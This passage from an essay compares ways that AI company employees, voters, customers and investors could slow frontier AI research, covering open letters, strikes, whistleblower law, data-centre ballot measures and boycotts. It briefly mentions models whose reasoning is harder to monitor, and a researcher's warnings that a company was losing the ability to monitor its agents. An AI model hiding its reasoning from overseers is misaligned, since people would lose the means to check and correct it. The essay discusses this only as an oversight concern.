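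After Google left, the data company Palantir took over part of the work, and Maven became a permanent Pentagon programme. Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025 and announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The protest therefore moved the work to other companies and kept Google out of it for several years. Google could easily give way because the contract was a tiny part of its business.

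A second campaign against military AI failed sooner. Early in 2026, as the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept terms that Anthropic had refused, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter urging their employers to refuse too. They thought the government was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google made deals with the Pentagon anyway. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had helped organise protests there, resigned in October and told an interviewer that staff should have gone on strike.

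AI staff made their most powerful threat to get a chief executive reinstated, not to slow research. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following week, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. OpenAI could not have kept developing models after losing nine-tenths of its staff. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had agreed to return and most of the board was leaving.

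But the staff risked unusually little by signing, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted one. They also stood to gain from Altman's return, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, might have collapsed without him. Employees who threatened to leave unless their company slowed down would have no rival offering to hire them all, and their shares could lose value if they succeeded. The episode shows how much power the staff of an AI company have when nearly all of them agree, but that agreement depended on a shared financial interest.

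### The letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" is the largest joint statement so far by people who build frontier AI. Reuters reported that more than 1,100 employees had signed it when it appeared on 28 July 2026, with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Within about a day, 1,224 had signed. The signers warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the American government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world control the pace of that research (Pacing the Frontier, 2026).

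The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

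Signing the letter carried very little risk. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were therefore mostly agreeing with their bosses in public. Only 13 people had signed a riskier letter in June 2024, in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public.

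Although signing required little of them, most employees did not sign. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count from the first evening, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The count used employee numbers from LinkedIn, which include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. If willingness to stop work follows the same pattern, a conditional pledge would draw most of its signers from Anthropic and do least to slow the companies that Anthropic's staff worry about.

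Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence banned, thought the letter's wording played down the danger. He said that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it. Zvi agreed that the wording was soft but thought it had won signatures that a blunter letter would have lost. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly for letting people know that others also saw a need for coordination. A conditional pledge depends on the same kind of knowledge, so the letter may have made one easier to organise.

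The companies kept competing after the letter. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra five weeks later. In the week of Anthropic's stock-market listing, Zvi's *AI #195* noted new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's 14-day wait, also came after the letter, but the companies' own security failures explain most of these at least as well as the letter does.

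Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published a record of how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the figures to measure the pace of AI progress. The White House has also set deadlines under its voluntary accord. Six companies agreed on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could make a later agreement to slow down easier to verify, but none of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI.

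### Agreements between rivals

Even companies that want to slow down together may fear breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), by the large American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as such an agreement. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. Congress could fix this with a short exemption, which should meet less resistance than a licensing law because it would not force anyone to do anything.

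*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes how such a pact might work. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous abilities would stop certain research and notify the others, which would stop similar work. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. A narrow trigger like this is easier to agree on than a general slowdown, but a company that didn't want to stop would have a reason to test its models less thoroughly.

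Employees may be freer than their companies to coordinate with rivals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, American law gives negotiations between unions more leeway than negotiations between companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to prevent Anthropic from building it. If both groups promised to refuse, neither company would need to fear that the other would get there first. This pledge would be conditional and cover only one technique, which makes it closer to the successful moratorium of 1974. By the blog's own account, the arrangement may be on the edge of legality.

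American law also protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. Recursive self-improvement would arguably count as a working condition because it could eliminate researchers' jobs. But the protection doesn't cover supervisors, and a company may hire replacements during a strike. The blog's argument relies less on this protection than on how hard it is to replace dozens of top researchers at once.

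After Jacob Coxon resigned, workers at several AI companies discussed the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some have formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). At Google DeepMind in London, a vote will decide whether a union negotiates for 1,200 employees. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Their main concern is military uses of AI, but the right could also protect employees who refuse to work on self-improving systems.

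### What one employee can do

An employee can refuse a particular project without leaving the company. In 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that separates one customer's computers from all others. Google needed it to win secret military work. Managers postponed the feature, but Google later found other ways to win such work, so the refusal only delayed the company. Refusal works best when the project has a deadline and few colleagues have the skills to take over.

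An employee who moves to safety work gives up less than one who resigns, and the move takes the same amount of labour out of capabilities research. If the company refills the old post, the move hardly affects the pace of that research, and its value depends on how much the employee adds to safety research.

Withholding publication slows the field only if others would have used the result. Grace suggests that journals could check a paper, announce that it exists without giving details, and record who was first, much as the physicists did in 1940. That would suit universities, but frontier companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and a secret method still speeds up the company that has it. Withholding a whole model also buys time, though perhaps not much. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. By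 August two graduate students had trained and released a similar model using about $50,000 of computing, and OpenAI released its own in November.

An employee could also keep a discovery from the company itself. When he signed the July letter, Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. Hiding results would involve the constant deception that Glover objected to, and would probably break the employee's contract.

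Reporting a danger is more honest but can be risky. Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI model may not break any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that press coverage, not the law, saved Daniel Kokotajlo's shares when he defied OpenAI. California's SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to manage such risks, so a researcher in pre-training may not qualify.

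The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former staff and contractors who report a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in September 2026 to pass it without a full vote. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

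In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had dealt with METR on the company's behalf, and said managers told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with it. He believed the true reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outside investigators.

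Astral Codex Ten advises anyone thinking of reporting a danger to see a lawyer first, because someone who complains to a manager, gets nowhere and then tells a journalist is easy to identify. Companies may also check who has opened a leaked document unusually often. A report can give a regulator grounds to act, or show other researchers that a condition of their pledge has been met, but it doesn't slow research by itself.

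### Votes on data centres

People outside the companies have had their clearest success in restricting data centres, the buildings that house the chips. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided dozens of local measures on them. By early the next morning, the tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot had found 45 measures, of which 33 restrictive ones had passed and six more were likely to, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. In the final results, voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

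The measures vary. Two cities in Ohio, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres with over three-quarters of the vote. Some places adopted pauses as short as 180 days. The most common limit, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical power, typically 25 megawatts. With the chips described earlier, a 25-megawatt site could do 10^25 operations in about 16 days. A model like the one in the earlier example, which needs 46 times as many operations, would take two years to train. Such a cap therefore keeps frontier training out of a town, but the company can build in another town.

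State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build, so the votes may give companies that already have plenty of computing power an advantage over those that don't. For now the votes mostly move construction and raise its cost. They would slow research if so many places followed that companies could not get enough power anywhere. If they cut the growth of computing power for experiments from 3.3-fold to 3-fold a year, the pace of research after one year would be about 6 per cent lower than otherwise with a weight of 0.7 on compute, or 4 per cent lower with a weight of 0.4. That would be a bigger effect than losing 5 per cent of researchers with a weight of 0.3, but nobody has measured how much growth the votes have prevented.

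Most of these voters were not trying to slow AI research. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Their opposition could fade if companies paid for their own power stations and cut people's bills. But it has survived even though the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group.

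### Lobbying, boycotts and shares

The votes have also made politicians easier to lobby. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres and for a pause in AI development (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more states (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

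A state can act while Washington is deadlocked. In November, California set out proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as sweeping. Most leading American laboratories are headquartered in the state, so a Californian rule could reach their researchers even if the chips were elsewhere. But lobbying for such a law doesn't slow research until a state passes it, and opponents can spend far more than supporters. Elon Musk alone gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI in the 2026 elections, according to Mother Jones.

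Almost anyone can join a customer boycott, but even a large one would barely reduce the companies' income. If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would lose $240 million a year, about what Meta agreed to pay one researcher over four years. Boycotts can still work by damaging a company's reputation. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts that newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, and found that the target made some concession in roughly a third of them. Companies conceded more often if the press paid attention and their reputation was already declining. But a concession over packaging or labour conditions is much smaller than an agreement to stop building better models. A boycott would mostly move business between developers, though it could slow research if large businesses took part and made their return depend on something specific, such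 as a public promise to pause if other developers did.

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and Anthropic's listing has opened it to this kind of pressure. Such proposals can win substantial support, as in February 2024, when 37.5 per cent of votes backed a request that Apple report on its use of AI. But asking a company for a report is a much smaller request than asking it to earn less, and most proposals do not bind the directors even if they pass. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold enough special shares to outvote everyone else.

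Investors have occasionally forced changes to a company's board. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three board seats by persuading large pension funds that Exxon was badly prepared for a move away from oil. Exxon later increased its production. Because an accident could ruin their investment, shareholders in an AI company would probably support spending on security and might welcome an outside auditor. They have much less reason to vote for a long pause.

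### The options compared

| Option | Who can use it | What it needs | Best evidence | Main weakness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge to stop | Frontier researchers | The right threshold, and signers at every leading company | The 1974 moratorium, for narrow limits | Nobody has tried one in AI, and a few dropouts can undo it | Slows research by weeks, more if it leads to a law |
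| Joint refusal or strike | Staff of one or more companies | Broad agreement and people who are hard to replace | OpenAI in November 2023; Project Maven | Staff profit from the work, and rivals can take it over | Slows research if rivals' staff join, otherwise moves it |
| Open letter | Any employee | A wording that many can accept | "Pacing the Frontier" | Signing can be so cheap that it commits nobody | None directly |
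| Refusing a project | One employee or a small team | A rare skill | Google's nine engineers in 2018 | A colleague may do it instead | Short delay to one project |
| Moving to safety work | Capabilities researchers | A suitable post | Shortages in some safety roles | The company refills the old post | Slight slowing, more safety work |
| Withholding publication | Academics, companies that publish | Everyone who has the result must agree | Fission research in 1940 | Whoever keeps the secret can still use it | Slows rivals |
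| Whistleblowing | Current and former staff | Legal advice and evidence | Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI | Weak protection for dangers that break no law | None directly, but can prompt action |
| Votes on data centres | Local residents | A ballot measure and a local grievance | 40 of 41 measures in November 2026 | Companies can build elsewhere | Moves construction and raises its cost |
| Lobbying | Anyone, especially constituents | Time, money and willing politicians | California's proposals after the midterms | The industry can spend far more | None until a law passes |
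| Customer boycott | Users and businesses | Publicity and one clear demand | Concessions in about a third of well-publicised boycotts | Customers switch to another developer | Mostly moves revenue |
| Shareholder pressure | Investors, especially large funds | Support from other shareholders | The 2024 vote at Apple | Most investors want growth | Raises spending on safeguards |
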